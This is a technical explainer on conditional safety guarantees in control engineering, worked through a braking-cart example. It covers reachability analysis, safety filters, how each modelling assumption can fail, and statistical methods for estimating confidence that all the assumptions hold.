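# Estimating the probability that every assumption behind a conditional safety guarantee holds

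## What a conditional safety guarantee promises

A conditional safety guarantee is a proved statement that a system is safe if certain stated assumptions are true. Control engineers prove such statements about drones, cars and robot arms, whose motion they can describe with equations. An assumption is a statement about the real system or its surroundings that the proof needs but does not prove, and that could be false. Anyone deciding whether to switch the system on therefore needs both the proof and an estimate of the probability that every assumption holds.

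The cart is x metres from the wall, rolls towards it at v metres per second, and can brake at a = 5 m/s². Something other than the brake (a slope, a gust, a knock from behind) may push it forward with an acceleration of at most D = 1 m/s². With the brake fully on and the push at its worst, the cart slows at a − D = 4 m/s². A body that slows at a steady rate r covers v²/(2r) before it stops, so the cart is safe against every allowed push when

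x ≥ v² / (2(a − D)).

At 10 m/s that comes to 12.5 m. With no push the cart would need only 10 m, so covering the worst case adds 2.5 m.

Subtracting one side from the other gives a safety value, V = x − v²/(2(a − D)), which is the gap left between cart and wall after a worst-case stop. At 10 m/s and 15 m from the wall, the value is 2.5 m. At 12 m it is −0.5 m, even though the cart has not hit anything yet. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the basic problem of safety-critical control: an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state from which nobody can avoid failure.

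### From the cart to Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability generalizes the cart calculation. It computes the states from which a controller can keep a system safe against the worst disturbance the model allows. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) sets the problem up as a game between two players with opposite aims. One player picks the control (for the cart, the braking) to keep the system as far from failure as possible. The other picks the disturbance to bring it as close to failure as possible, and can react to what the first player has done so far but cannot foresee what the first will do next. Real gusts and slopes are not chosen to cause failure, but a controller that withstands the most harmful disturbance at every instant also withstands milder ones.

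Write z for the state (for the cart, distance and speed together), u for the control, d for the disturbance, and f(z, u, d) for the rate at which the state changes. Let l(z) be the present margin, the distance from failure right now. The value function V(z, t) is the smallest margin that will occur between time t and the end of the period, T, when both players play their best. It satisfies

min { ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(z, u, d), l(z) − V(z, t) } = 0, with V(z, T) = l(z).

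The first term in the braces is the rate at which V changes along the motion when the control raises it and the disturbance lowers it, each as fast as possible. The second is the current margin minus the smallest margin to come. Neither term can be negative, and at least one must be zero. Either V stays constant when the control and disturbance are both chosen optimally, or the margin will never be smaller than it is now.

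The cart's formula passes this test. The cart's distance changes at rate −v and its speed at rate −u + d, while V has slope 1 in distance and −v/4 in speed. V therefore changes at rate −v + (v/4)(u − d), which is zero with full braking (u = 5) and the worst push (d = 1).

The safe set is the set of states where V is zero or more. Some writers count zero itself as unsafe, so the cart would have to stop just short of the wall rather than at it. The states outside the safe set form the backward reachable tube. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains that the word "tube" means a failure at any moment in the period counts, not only one at the end. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) notes that, under the same model, the safe set contains every other set of allowed states within which a controller could hold the system, so it restricts the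 machine as little as any valid certificate can.

A safety filter uses the value function to decide when to override a controller. It lets the controller act freely until the system is about to leave the safe set, then takes over. In the cart's case, the ordinary controller drives while V is positive, and the filter applies the full brake when V reaches zero. Fisac and colleagues tried the same rule on a quadrotor, modelled like the cart by one position and one speed. Its flight controller had not yet learned anything and all its settings were zero, so it began by letting the vehicle drop. At the edge of the safe set the filter ordered full thrust, and the quadrotor ended up hovering a little above the floor. After about a minute the learning controller was roughly following its intended path, and the filter intervened only on the steep descents. *Human-AI Safety* proposes applying the idea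 to generative AI, with a filter that would, for instance, reword a chatbot's advice so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl, but the proposal has no value function comparable to the cart's.

### Breaking the five assumptions one at a time

*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019), whose running example is nearly the same position-and-speed model, notes that the real dynamics, disturbance bounds or surroundings may differ from the assumed ones. The table shows what happens to the cart when each assumption fails in turn while the other four hold and the push is as strong as possible. The sizes of the errors are illustrative. The last column gives the speed at which a cart initially travelling at 10 m/s hits the wall if it relies on the 12.5 m figure.

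| Assumption | What the proof takes for granted | How it fails | Distance needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model class | Full braking begins at once | The brake takes 0.1 s to act | 13.8 m | 3.2 m/s |
| Disturbance bound | No push exceeds 1 m/s² | A push of 1.5 m/s² | 14.3 m | 3.5 m/s |
| State estimate | Measured distance and speed are right | The true speed is 10.3 m/s | 13.3 m | 2.5 m/s |
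| Numerical computation | The stored safety value is not too high | Grid error of 0.2 m, so braking starts at 12.3 m | 12.5 m | 1.3 m/s |
| Specification | The cart ends at its modelled outline | A load sticks out 0.4 m in front | 12.9 m | 1.8 m/s |

Small errors do a surprising amount of damage because the impact speed grows with the square root of the missing distance. With a shortfall of only 20 cm, the cart still hits at a brisk walking pace.

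A similar delay affects any robot with a digital controller, which updates its commands at intervals, while the theory assumes that it can switch at any instant. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, isolated this effect in simulation. A car-like robot crossed an enclosure with four obstacles, with perfect knowledge of its own state and an exact model of its motion, under a main controller that deliberately ignored the obstacles. With updates every 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, the standard filter kept the robot safe in only 5 to 11 runs out of 100. Borquez then enlarged the region in which the filter takes over, to allow for one whole interval of delay, and the count rose to between 67 and 86. Borquez offers a proof that the enlarged region makes the robot safe under interval control, yet at least 14 runs in every 100 still ended in a collision.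 Borquez attributes these collisions to the underlying value function, which still assumes continuous control, even though the enlarged region was meant to remove that assumption.

The disturbance bound failed in a physical experiment. Fisac and colleagues gave a quadrotor a bound of ±2 m/s², more than wide enough for ordinary flight, and then switched on a fan near the floor. Flying on the computed guarantee alone, the vehicle struck the ground repeatedly. In a second flight, a monitor checked the bound against the disturbances the vehicle was experiencing, and the vehicle kept clear of the fan. Widening the bound in advance makes such a failure less likely but requires a larger safety margin. If the cart's designer set D = 3 to be safe, the cart would have to brake 25 m from the wall, and with D = 5 no distance would be enough.

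Even with a correct value function, a filter can give little protection if errors in the state estimate make it look up the wrong state. Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, ran a simulated quadrotor past a round obstacle of radius 0.5 m, with initial position errors of about 15 cm standard deviation in each direction. With a filter that treated the estimate as the true state, the quadrotor collided in 70.8% of 2,000 runs. In a similar test, a simulated car collided in 61.3% of runs with no disturbance, so the filter's failures came from the estimate alone. These are not accident rates for real vehicles, since the main controllers were steering at the obstacles and nearly every unfiltered run crashed.

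The numerical assumption hardly arises for the cart, because a formula gives V exactly. Most systems have no such formula, so a computer has to solve the equation at the points of a grid. Borquez's three-dimensional robot needed about 5.1 million points for a spacing of 2 cm and 2 degrees. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) puts the practical limit of the grid method at six dimensions. For larger systems researchers train neural networks to approximate V, as *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) does for a six-dimensional rocket landing. The error in that approximation then has to be accounted for as well.

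The specification, the formal statement of what counts as unsafe, differs from the other assumptions because if it is wrong, the load can hit the wall even when the mathematics is flawless and the cart moves exactly as predicted. Borquez widened every obstacle by 0.17 m to allow for the robot's body. If the designer had left that out, the proof would still have been valid, but only for a robot with no width.

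An extra margin helps, but it does not remove the assumptions. A cart that brakes at 15 m would survive any one of the five failures in the table, but not the stronger push and the misread speed together, which need 15.2 m. Its guarantee is still conditional, but on weaker assumptions that are more likely to be true.

### Why the proof contains no probability

Number the assumptions A1 to An. The theorem then has the form

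if A1 and A2 and … and An, then the system is safe.

The mathematician has proved only the "if … then". The figure of 12.5 m follows from D = 1 whether somebody spent a month measuring the pushes on that floor or picked 1 because it was a round number. If the true figure were 1.5, the theorem would still be true, but it would not apply to this cart. Fisac and colleagues call this dependence on a valid model the fundamental limitation of every model-based safety analysis.

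If the theorem's "if … then" is sound, the system is safe whenever all the assumptions hold, so the probability of safety is at least the probability that they all hold together, the joint confidence. It may well be higher, because a broken assumption does not always lead to a crash. For example, a cart whose speed reads 0.3 m/s too low but which meets a push of only 0.3 m/s² stops in 11.3 m, within its 12.5 m. The theorem supplies only this inequality, so an assessor has to estimate the joint confidence from evidence about each assumption and a rule for combining the separate figures.

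Some researchers instead build the probability into the theorem, which works up to a point. *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation* (2026) gives two versions of a guarantee for a robot arm. If the engineers know in advance how fast the disturbance can change, the guarantee is absolute. If they estimate that limit from recent data, the guarantee holds with at least a chosen probability, assuming the data are exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information. A gust that builds up steadily would violate this assumption. Paudel and Borquez likewise prove that, with their usual setting, a robot moving in the plane is clear of the obstacle at any given instant with a probability of at least about 98.9%, provided that the estimation errors follow a bell curve whose width the estimator reports correctly. Both theorems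 suit real machines better than an unqualified guarantee of safety. But each probability depends on a further assumption, and neither theorem gives the probability that its own premises are true.

"Confidence" here means that last kind of probability, an assessor's probability that a statement is true given the evidence. Doubt is one minus confidence. Confidence is a judgement, not a long-run frequency, although people write both as percentages. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) separates uncertainty "in the world" from uncertainty "about the world". The next toss of a coin known to be fair is uncertain in the first sense. Whether the coin is fair is uncertain in the second sense, and enough tosses will reduce that uncertainty.

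Littlewood and Rushby's main example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs on about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, which is a frequency. The secondary system is hard-wired and so simple that its designers might claim it has no design faults at all, which is either true or false. Littlewood and Rushby show that the probability of this claim being true can still be treated as a frequency, by imagining the design as a random draw from all the designs that the same problem and development process might have produced. The assessors would not know that frequency for certain, so they would have to express their beliefs about it as subjective probabilities.

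A single claim can contain both kinds of number. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto on how to argue that a system is dependable, works through a claim that a system's probability of failure on demand is x, with confidence c. Here x is a frequency, and c describes how well the evidence supports it. A thorough argument addresses doubts about each separately.

Most of the cart's assumptions are either-or. Suppose an assessor has confidence 0.95 that no push on a certain floor exceeds 1 m/s². The assessor thinks this statement is probably true, in which case no trip meets a stronger push, but leaves a 5% chance that it is false. This does not mean that one trip in twenty meets a stronger push. If the statement is false, strong pushes might come once a year or, if the floor slopes more than the drawings show, on every trip. A day spent measuring the floor might settle which of these cases holds.

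## Listing the assumptions so that each can be tested

To make a testable list, an assessor reads the assumptions off the proof, restates each as a claim about the real system that an observation could refute, specifies its scope, and looks for assumptions that nobody wrote down. In a proof, an assumption about disturbances is usually just "the disturbance is at most D". Before measuring a floor to test this, the assessor has to decide which floor to measure, what counts as a push, and how long the limit has to hold.

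### From the model to the machine

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, put the link between proof and machine in exact form. They describe a situation by four things: the real system w, its environment e, the model m, and the offline material x behind the model, such as measurements or training data. An abstract guarantee is a property of m and x alone. The cart's 12.5 m is one, and a mathematician could prove it before anybody built a cart. An operational guarantee is a property of w and e: this cart, on this floor, stops short of this wall. An assumption A may concern all four, and it connects the two guarantees:

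if (m, x) satisfies the abstract guarantee and A holds for (w, e, m, x), then (w, e) satisfies the operational guarantee.

If A is false, the guarantee implies nothing about the machine. Li and colleagues also require that an assumption could be either true or false. They excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably" because nothing would clearly violate them.

They then extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers, published from 2014 to 2024, on control, verification and safety checks during operation. They gave each assumption one or more of 14 subject tags, assigning 637 tags in total. Modelling accounted for 53.8% of the tags, and sensing and perception for only 8.5%.

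That second figure looks low, given how often the simulated quadrotor crashed when its filter relied on a poor position estimate. Li and colleagues warn that some assumptions about sensors may have been counted under their broadest tag, for the choice of mathematical representation, which may partly explain the low figure. They add that page limits may explain some omissions, so the survey is evidence about papers, not deployed machines. Still, an assessor who starts from a published list should expect it to include few assumptions about sensing.

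Many of the safety guarantees held only from a declared region of starting states. Any system that has to brake needs such a restriction. For example, a cart travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall one metre away will hit it under any controller. Li and colleagues still count the restriction as a gap, since safety would ideally not depend on where the system starts. They sensibly recommend stating the shape and size of the starting region along with the guarantee.

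### Reading the assumptions off the proof

Some assumptions are stated explicitly. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a reachability analysis determines its value function for specified dynamics, actuation limits, constraints and disturbance assumptions, so the list can start with these four. Phrases like "given", "subject to" and "provided that" often introduce others.

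Others come to light only when a proof fails. Platzer and Quesel, in *European Train Control System* (2009), modelled the rules by which a train must slow down before the end of the track it has permission to use. The model they built from the official specification was unsafe. They worked out which extra conditions would make the proof succeed, and found that the specification did not state them. For a train that has to stop completely, with braking deceleration b and a disturbance of up to u, one condition is

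v² ≤ 2(b − u) × (distance left).

This is the cart's formula with b = 5 and u = 1. The train must satisfy it at the start, so the starting state belongs on the list of assumptions.

Another condition concerns reaction time. If the controller may take ε seconds to respond, while the train is still accelerating at up to A, braking must begin at a distance of at least

v²/(2(b − u)) + ((A + u)/(b − u) + 1) × ((A + u)ε²/2 + εv).

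The last bracket is the distance covered before the brakes respond. The fraction in front of it accounts for the extra stopping distance caused by the speed gained in that time. With the motor off, the formula gives the 13.8 m already found for a cart at 10 m/s whose brake takes 0.1 s to act. If the motor is still accelerating the cart at 2 m/s², the cart needs 14.3 m. Timing and actuator limits (what the brake and motor can do) therefore need their own lines in the list of assumptions.

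An assessor can also go through a finished proof and ask what justifies each step. The leftover assumption of continuous control enters Borquez's proof for the enlarged takeover region through a citation of an earlier result that the safe controller, once it has taken over, can keep the robot out of the unsafe set.

### Restating the cart's assumptions

The original proof for the cart assumes that the brake acts instantly. No brake does, so confidence in that assumption is zero and no measurement is needed. The designer can either prove a theorem that allows for a braking delay or make a weaker claim.

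The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof, publish a list of assumptions called *What the Proofs Assume*. One assumption is that the hardware model covers every channel through which information could leak. The developers know that this is false, so they claim only that secrets do not leak through the channels in the model. For the cart, a theorem that tolerates more delay is the better choice. The designer allows for a delay of up to 0.1 s and starts braking at 13.8 m.

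"The measured distance and speed are right" is also false if taken literally, because no measurement is exact. Only errors in one direction do harm, so the claim can be limited to errors in that direction. The table restates all eight assumptions. Each claim covers one cart on one named floor for one mission, which is a single trip from when the filter starts until the cart is at rest.

| Assumption | Claim about the real cart | An observation that would refute it | When it can fail |
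|---|---|---|---|
| Model class | Under full braking the cart slows at a steady rate from any speed up to 10 m/s | The brake fades during a test stop | Once for all |
| Numerical computation | The stored safety value is never above the model's true value | An exact calculation gives a lower value | Once for all |
| Specification | The modelled outline covers every load the cart may carry | A permitted load sticks out in front | Once for all |
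| Disturbance bound | No push exceeds 1 m/s² | An accelerometer records a push of 1.2 m/s² | Any mission |
| State estimate | The readings never make the cart seem farther from the wall, or slower, than it is | A tape measure shows 14.6 m when the sensor shows 15 m | Any mission |
| Starting state | The cart has room to stop when the filter starts up | The filter starts up at 10 m/s, 12 m from the wall | Any mission |
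| Actuator limits | The brake alone slows a full load by at least 5 m/s², with the motor off | A brake test gives 4.5 m/s² | Any mission |
| Timing | The brake is fully on within 0.1 s of the command | A log shows a delay of 0.15 s | Any mission |

A claim about the state estimate is harder to write when the estimate comes from a camera and a neural network. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derived such a claim for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. The network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. The researchers first confirmed that the rest of the system was safe if the network's estimates were always right. Then they allowed the network to output any estimate, traced which outputs could take the aircraft off the taxiway or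 turn it too far, and prohibited those.

The result is the weakest assumption that still guarantees safety, and it breaks down into rules that engineers can test on single pictures. For example, if the aircraft is 2.7 to 8 m to one side and turned 12 to 35 degrees towards that side, one rule allows the network to report that the aircraft is near the centre or that it is pointing roughly straight ahead, but not both. Testing these rules is better than measuring plain accuracy because they permit mistakes that do not affect safety.

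### Failures once for all and failures on any mission

Whether the model class, the solver's output and the specification are each correct doesn't vary from mission to mission, at least until somebody changes the cart. If the designer forgot a permitted load, for example, the specification is wrong on every mission. But a strong push or a misread speed can occur on one mission and not the next.

The two sorts of doubt change differently with the number of missions, so every probability needs a stated unit. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that the specification is wrong, and that too strong a push occurs on one mission in 1,000, independently of the others. For a single mission, the specification is the bigger worry, at 2% against 0.1%. Over 1,000 missions, the chance of at least one such push rises to 63%, while the chance that the specification is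 wrong stays at 2%. More missions give a wrong specification more opportunities to cause a crash, but they do not make it more likely to be wrong.

Păsăreanu and colleagues found the same growth when they calculated the probability that the aircraft's network would violate its assumption at least once during a run. They took the network's error rates from 11,108 images. As the run got longer, the probability approached 1 for both a more accurate and a less accurate network. "The perception assumption holds with probability 0.99" therefore means little without a run length.

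The disturbance bound can fail on any mission, but part of the doubt about it concerns the floor, which stays the same from one mission to the next. Suppose the assessor gives a 5% probability that the floor is bad, meaning that pushes on it can exceed 1 m/s², and that a bad floor produces such a push on 1% of missions. The probability that the bound fails on the next mission is then 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%. Treating 1,000 missions as independent would give a probability of 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%, that it fails at least once. The correct figure is 5%, because in this example the bound fails only if the floor is bad, and a bad floor will almost certainly produce such a push within 1,000 missions.

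Li and colleagues recommend a form of guarantee that keeps these two parts separate:

Pr over data sets [ Pr over runs [the guarantee holds] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here α is the share of runs that may fail, and δ is the chance that the engineers collected misleading data. With α = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, at most one run in 1,000 fails unless the data were misleading, which happens in at most one in 20 data collections. Reporting only "99.9% safe" would leave out this chance of up to 5%, which further missions would not reduce.

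### Counting each doubt once

A longer list makes it easier to count the same doubt twice. When the cart had five assumptions, a slow brake counted as a failure of the model class. Now that timing is listed separately, the assessor has to stop including the slow brake in the doubt about the model class. A worn brake is harder to assign to one assumption. If it delivers 4.5 m/s² instead of 5, it affects the cart's motion in the same way as an extra push of 0.5 m/s², and the assessor cannot distinguish the two using stop tests on the whole cart.

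One way to avoid counting a failure more than once is to judge the assumptions in a fixed order, supposing each time that all the earlier ones hold. Each failure then counts only against the first assumption it violates. For example, if the actuator limits come before the disturbance bound, a worn brake that violates both counts only against the actuator limits.

The same rule keeps the total constant when somebody splits an assumption A into two parts, A1 and A2:

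P(not A) = P(not A1) + P(A1 and not A2).

Suppose an assessor assigns a 4% probability that the state estimate is wrong, then splits the assumption that it is right into one about the distance reading and one about the speed reading. If the probability that the distance reading is wrong is 1%, the probability that the distance is right and the speed is wrong is 3%. The total should stay at 4%, because splitting the assumption adds no evidence.

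In practice, people's estimates change when an assumption is split into parts. *Support Theory* (1994) reports evidence that people judge an event more probable when its description lists the separate ways it could happen. An engineer who divides the sensors into six lines and leaves the brake as one will probably overestimate the chance that the sensors fail. Splitting still makes sense where the parts need different tests. It may also remind someone of a failure that the first estimate left out, in which case the estimated chance of failure should rise for the undivided assumption too.

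### Whether the list is complete

People are poor at noticing what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978, reprinted 2012) showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start. Each diagram had between four and eight branches, including one for "all other problems". The subjects, including experienced garage mechanics, were quite insensitive to omissions. A reviewer's impression that nothing is missing is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete.

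The step from abstract to operational guarantee depends on the list being complete, which is itself an assumption. No theorem shows that the listed conditions cover every way a real cart could differ from its model. Platzer and Quesel proved their conditions necessary and sufficient, but only for the train in their equations.

Even a machine-checked proof may depend on assumptions that nobody has listed. The seL4 developers admit that in one part of their work, on how the kernel itself uses memory, the checker does not force them to list every necessary condition, so readers have to trust that they found them all. They also advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about the assumptions instead, because these are much more likely to cause problems.

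A checklist from outside the project can help the assessor find missing assumptions. The 14 tags of Li and colleagues include human behaviour and tampering, and none of the cart's eight claims covers either. If a worker in a hurry switched the filter off, the cart could run into the wall even though all eight claims were true. The assessor can add a claim that the filter stays on, and may add another in response to a reviewer's specific objection (called a "defeater" in safety cases).

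The list still needs a final assumption that nothing unlisted will break the guarantee, and the estimated probability that this assumption fails should be above zero. That probability is the hardest to estimate, but a cart hitting the wall while every other assumption holds would refute the final one. Run-time checks may catch a milder case, in which the cart moves in a way that none of the listed failures would explain.

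## Estimating confidence in the model, the disturbance bounds and the state estimate

The cart's assumptions about the disturbance bound, the state estimate and the model class need evidence from the real machine and statistics to interpret it. Brake strength and delay also need measuring, but a bench test can do that fairly directly. The calculation that turns measurements into a confidence has assumptions of its own.

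### Learning a disturbance bound from data

To measure a disturbance, an engineer compares the model's predicted acceleration with the acceleration in the cart's log. If the model predicts slowing at 5 m/s² under full braking and the log shows 4.6 m/s², the engineer treats the difference of 0.4 m/s², called the residual, as a push. Using the largest residual as the bound would ignore where each push occurred and give no guidance about parts of the floor that the cart has not yet crossed.

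Much of the recent work on learned bounds starts from a method of Fisac and colleagues, who fitted the residuals with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions. The engineer first states roughly how large the disturbance is likely to be and how quickly it can change from one state to the next. The measurements then make most of the candidate functions improbable. The result is a bell curve for the disturbance at every state, narrow near the measurements and wide far from them. If the curve at some state has mean m and standard deviation σ, the bound there runs from

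m − zσ to m + zσ,

where z is the number of standard deviations that captures a chosen probability (2.58 for 99%). On a stretch of floor with an expected push of 0.2 m/s² and a standard deviation of 0.3, the 99% bound runs from −0.57 to 0.97 m/s², so the cart's D = 1 just covers it.

That 99% applies to one state at a time, and the cart passes through many. If 100 places each had an independent 99% bound, the probability that all 100 bounds hold would be only 37%. Neighbouring places have similar pushes, so the actual joint probability is higher, but Fisac and colleagues found it hard to compute because the numerical methods available to them could handle only about 25 points at once. They proved that the bound only has to hold along one contour of the value function, such as all the states from which the cart would stop exactly 1 m short of the wall, provided that the filter acts there.

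In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, Oh et al. (2026) found a multiplier on the standard deviation that covers all the states together. They drew 1,000 random functions from a Gaussian process conditioned on the data and recorded each function's largest deviation from the mean on a grid. Covering 99% of the functions took 5.3 standard deviations, compared with 3.0 for a single state of the same system. Covering the whole continuous range instead of just the grid took 7.3. If the cart's floor needed a multiplier of 5.3, the bound of 0.97 m/s² would rise to 1.8 m/s², and the cart would have to start braking at 17.2 m instead of 13.8 m.

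Oh and colleagues first tested the method on a system drawn from the Gaussian process it assumed, so the good results there check the mathematics but not the assumption. They then tried a system with polynomial equations, which did not fit the assumed process. At the 90% setting, the true system stayed within the computed bounds under each of three smoothness assumptions, though only narrowly under the roughest (4.30 standard deviations, with a limit of 4.44). This evidence is encouraging but thin, because it covers one system with noise-free data, checked at 10,000 of 100 million grid points. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) had already noted that such bounds required restrictive assumptions, and derived one under weaker assumptions.

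A more basic concern for the cart is that Fisac and colleagues treat the disturbance as a fixed function of the state, so the same position and speed always bring the same push. This describes a slope but not a knock from behind, and a Gaussian process fitted to a week of data without knocks will give a narrow bound with a high stated probability.

Re-estimating the bound as the robot moves may not help with knocks. *One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) treats a four-legged robot as a simple car and counts every departure from that model as a disturbance. It compares the robot's position with the one predicted two seconds earlier and divides the error by two seconds. It collects these estimates over a two-second window, discards the most extreme fifth, and sets the bound at the mean plus two standard deviations of the rest. The averaging keeps out sensor noise and suits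 a steady disturbance such as a slippery floor. But if the cart used the same method, a shove of 3 m/s² lasting 0.1 s would average out to 0.15 m/s² over two seconds, and the trimming might discard that estimate too.

### What 150 clean missions show

Knocks are easier to count than to model. Suppose the cart completes 150 missions with an accelerometer on board, and no push exceeds 1 m/s². If a fraction q of all missions contain a stronger push, and missions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − q)¹⁵⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

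q = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 2.0%.

This is the 95% upper limit on the rate, approximately 3 divided by the number of missions. A rate above 2% is still possible, but it would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

The 2% is an upper limit on how often missions exceed the bound, and the 95% describes the method, which sets that limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. Neither figure is the probability that the next mission stays within the bound, so the assessor cannot conclude from them that this probability is 98%. Even an assessor who reads the 95% as the probability that the rate is below 2% can infer only a confidence of at least 0.95 × 0.98, or about 93%, because the calculation puts no limit on the rate in the remaining 5% of cases.

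To get a confidence, the assessor has to state how probable each rate seemed before the missions began (a prior). If every rate from 0 to 100% seemed equally probable, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

P(the next mission stays within the bound) = (150 + 1)/(150 + 2) ≈ 99.3%.

With this uniform prior, the probability that the rate is below 2% comes to 95.3%, which almost matches the upper limit.

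The result depends heavily on the prior. The assessor in the earlier example gave a 5% probability that the floor is bad, with excessive pushes on 1% of missions if it is bad and on none otherwise. After 150 clean missions, that 5% falls to 1.2%, and the probability of an excessive push on the next mission is about 0.01%, compared with 0.7% under the uniform prior. The gap widens over the next 1,000 missions. The probability of at least one excessive push is 1.2% under the two-floor prior but 87% under the uniform prior, which gives no weight to a floor where such pushes never happen. Both calculations use the same 150 missions, so readers need to know the prior to judge the result.

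### Calibrating without a prior

Conformal prediction uses the ranking of past results and needs no prior. Engineers record a score for each calibration mission, such as the strongest push, and use one of the highest scores as the bound for the next mission. If the missions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the next score is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. After 150 missions, the chance that the next one brings a stronger push than any before it is therefore at most 1 in 151, or about 0.7%. For 95% coverage, the engineers can use the 144th smallest score, because 95% of 151 rounds up to 144. The pushes need not follow any known distribution, but exchangeability fails if the floor wears, the loads get heavier or winter arrives. The probability is also an average over possible next missions, so coverage may be worse on the steepest route.

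Seo and Bajcsy (2026), in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, apply conformal prediction to robots without written equations of motion. A neural network called a world model learns from camera images to predict what follows each action. It encodes each scene as a long list of numbers with no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot specify a limit in m/s². Seo and Bajcsy instead limit how far the next state may depart from the network's prediction, and they exclude states unlike those in the training data. To set the limit, they measure the gap between the predicted and actual next states in runs held out of training. Because successive steps of a run depend on each other and so are not exchangeable, Seo and Bajcsy keep only the largest gap in each run and treat whole runs as exchangeable. The resulting probability therefore applies to a whole run.

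One test of the limit used a simulated car that random disturbances pushed off course, a system simple enough that the true safe set could be computed. With a limit calibrated on 1,000 runs, the filter passed 6.6% of unsafe states as safe and rejected 2.3% of safe ones. Halving the limit made it pass 27% of unsafe states, and doubling the limit made it reject 73% of safe ones, so the calibrated limit was evidently about the right size. The limit was meant to cover 99% of runs, but the filter still misjudged 6.6% of unsafe states, since covering the disturbances does not make the rest of a learned system correct.

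Seo and Bajcsy also calibrated the method on 50 runs of a real robot arm sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the method cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%. With 50 runs, the ranking argument cannot guarantee coverage above 50/51, or about 98%. They warn that the coverage may weaken as the search for bad outcomes moves away from the calibration data. The search also cannot find an outcome that the network never learned to represent.

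### From one step to a whole mission

Many methods give a probability for a single control step, and a mission contains thousands of steps. Suppose the state estimate has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous error on each step, and the cart updates its estimate 100 times a second during a one-minute mission. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous error in 6,000 steps is

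1 − (1 − 0.00001)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5.8%.

The 6,000 chances add up to 6%, and the true figure cannot exceed that, however the steps depend on each other. The true figure may be much lower if errors come in long bursts, because the same number of bad steps then occurs in fewer missions.

To show that the chance of a dangerous error is at most 1% per mission, an assessor can show that it is at most 1 in 600,000 per step. By the rule of 3 divided by n, this takes 1.8 million independent steps without such an error, or 300 missions. Applying the rule directly to missions also gives 300, so counting steps doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Counting steps can also mislead, because steps within a mission are rarely independent.

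### Building estimation error into the guarantee

To test a state estimate, engineers compare it with a more accurate reference, such as surveyed marks on the floor or a motion-capture system. They also need to check that the reported uncertainty matches the size of the errors. If the errors follow a bell curve and the estimator reports a standard deviation of 10 cm, about 32% of the errors should be larger than 10 cm and about 5% larger than 20 cm. If the shares are much higher, the reported standard deviation is too small.

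Even with a good estimator, a safety filter that treats the estimate as the true state can let the vehicle crash. Paudel and Borquez, who include such a filter in their quadrotor test, give two reasons. The true state may already be outside the safe set by the time the estimate reaches the edge. The estimation error also changes as new measurements arrive, so a margin that covers it now may be too small a second later.

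They address this by running the reachability computation on the state estimate and its uncertainty, which are available to the controller. For the quadrotor, this means nine variables instead of six. They enlarge the failure set by κ standard deviations of the position error, measured in the direction where the position is least certain. With κ = 3 and a standard deviation of 10 cm, the cart would treat the wall as 30 cm nearer. They also let the disturbance player choose the difference between each expected and actual measurement, up to κ standard deviations. A surprising measurement makes the estimate jump, so the computation allows for the worst such jump as well as the worst wind.

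The computation also predicts how the uncertainty will change. In one test, a car found its position from a beacon whose signal became noisier with distance. The obstacle was enlarged by about 0.3 m near the beacon and about 1.2 m far from it, and the filter could account for this growth in advance.

The 98.9% that Paudel and Borquez prove for any single instant applies while the value is positive and κ = 3. The general formula for this minimum probability is

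1 − e^(−κ²/2),

which gives only 86.5% for κ = 2. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs that ended in a collision, with κ = 3 throughout. The ranges in the last row cover three levels of initial uncertainty.

| Simulated test | Estimate taken as true | Fixed margin for typical uncertainty | Fixed margin for largest uncertainty | Changing uncertainty built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor passing an obstacle | 70.8% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
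| Car driving away from its beacon | 61.3% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |
| Vehicle evading a pursuer | 24.3–30.4% | 7.1–10.7% | 4.1–7.2% | 0.1–2.5% |

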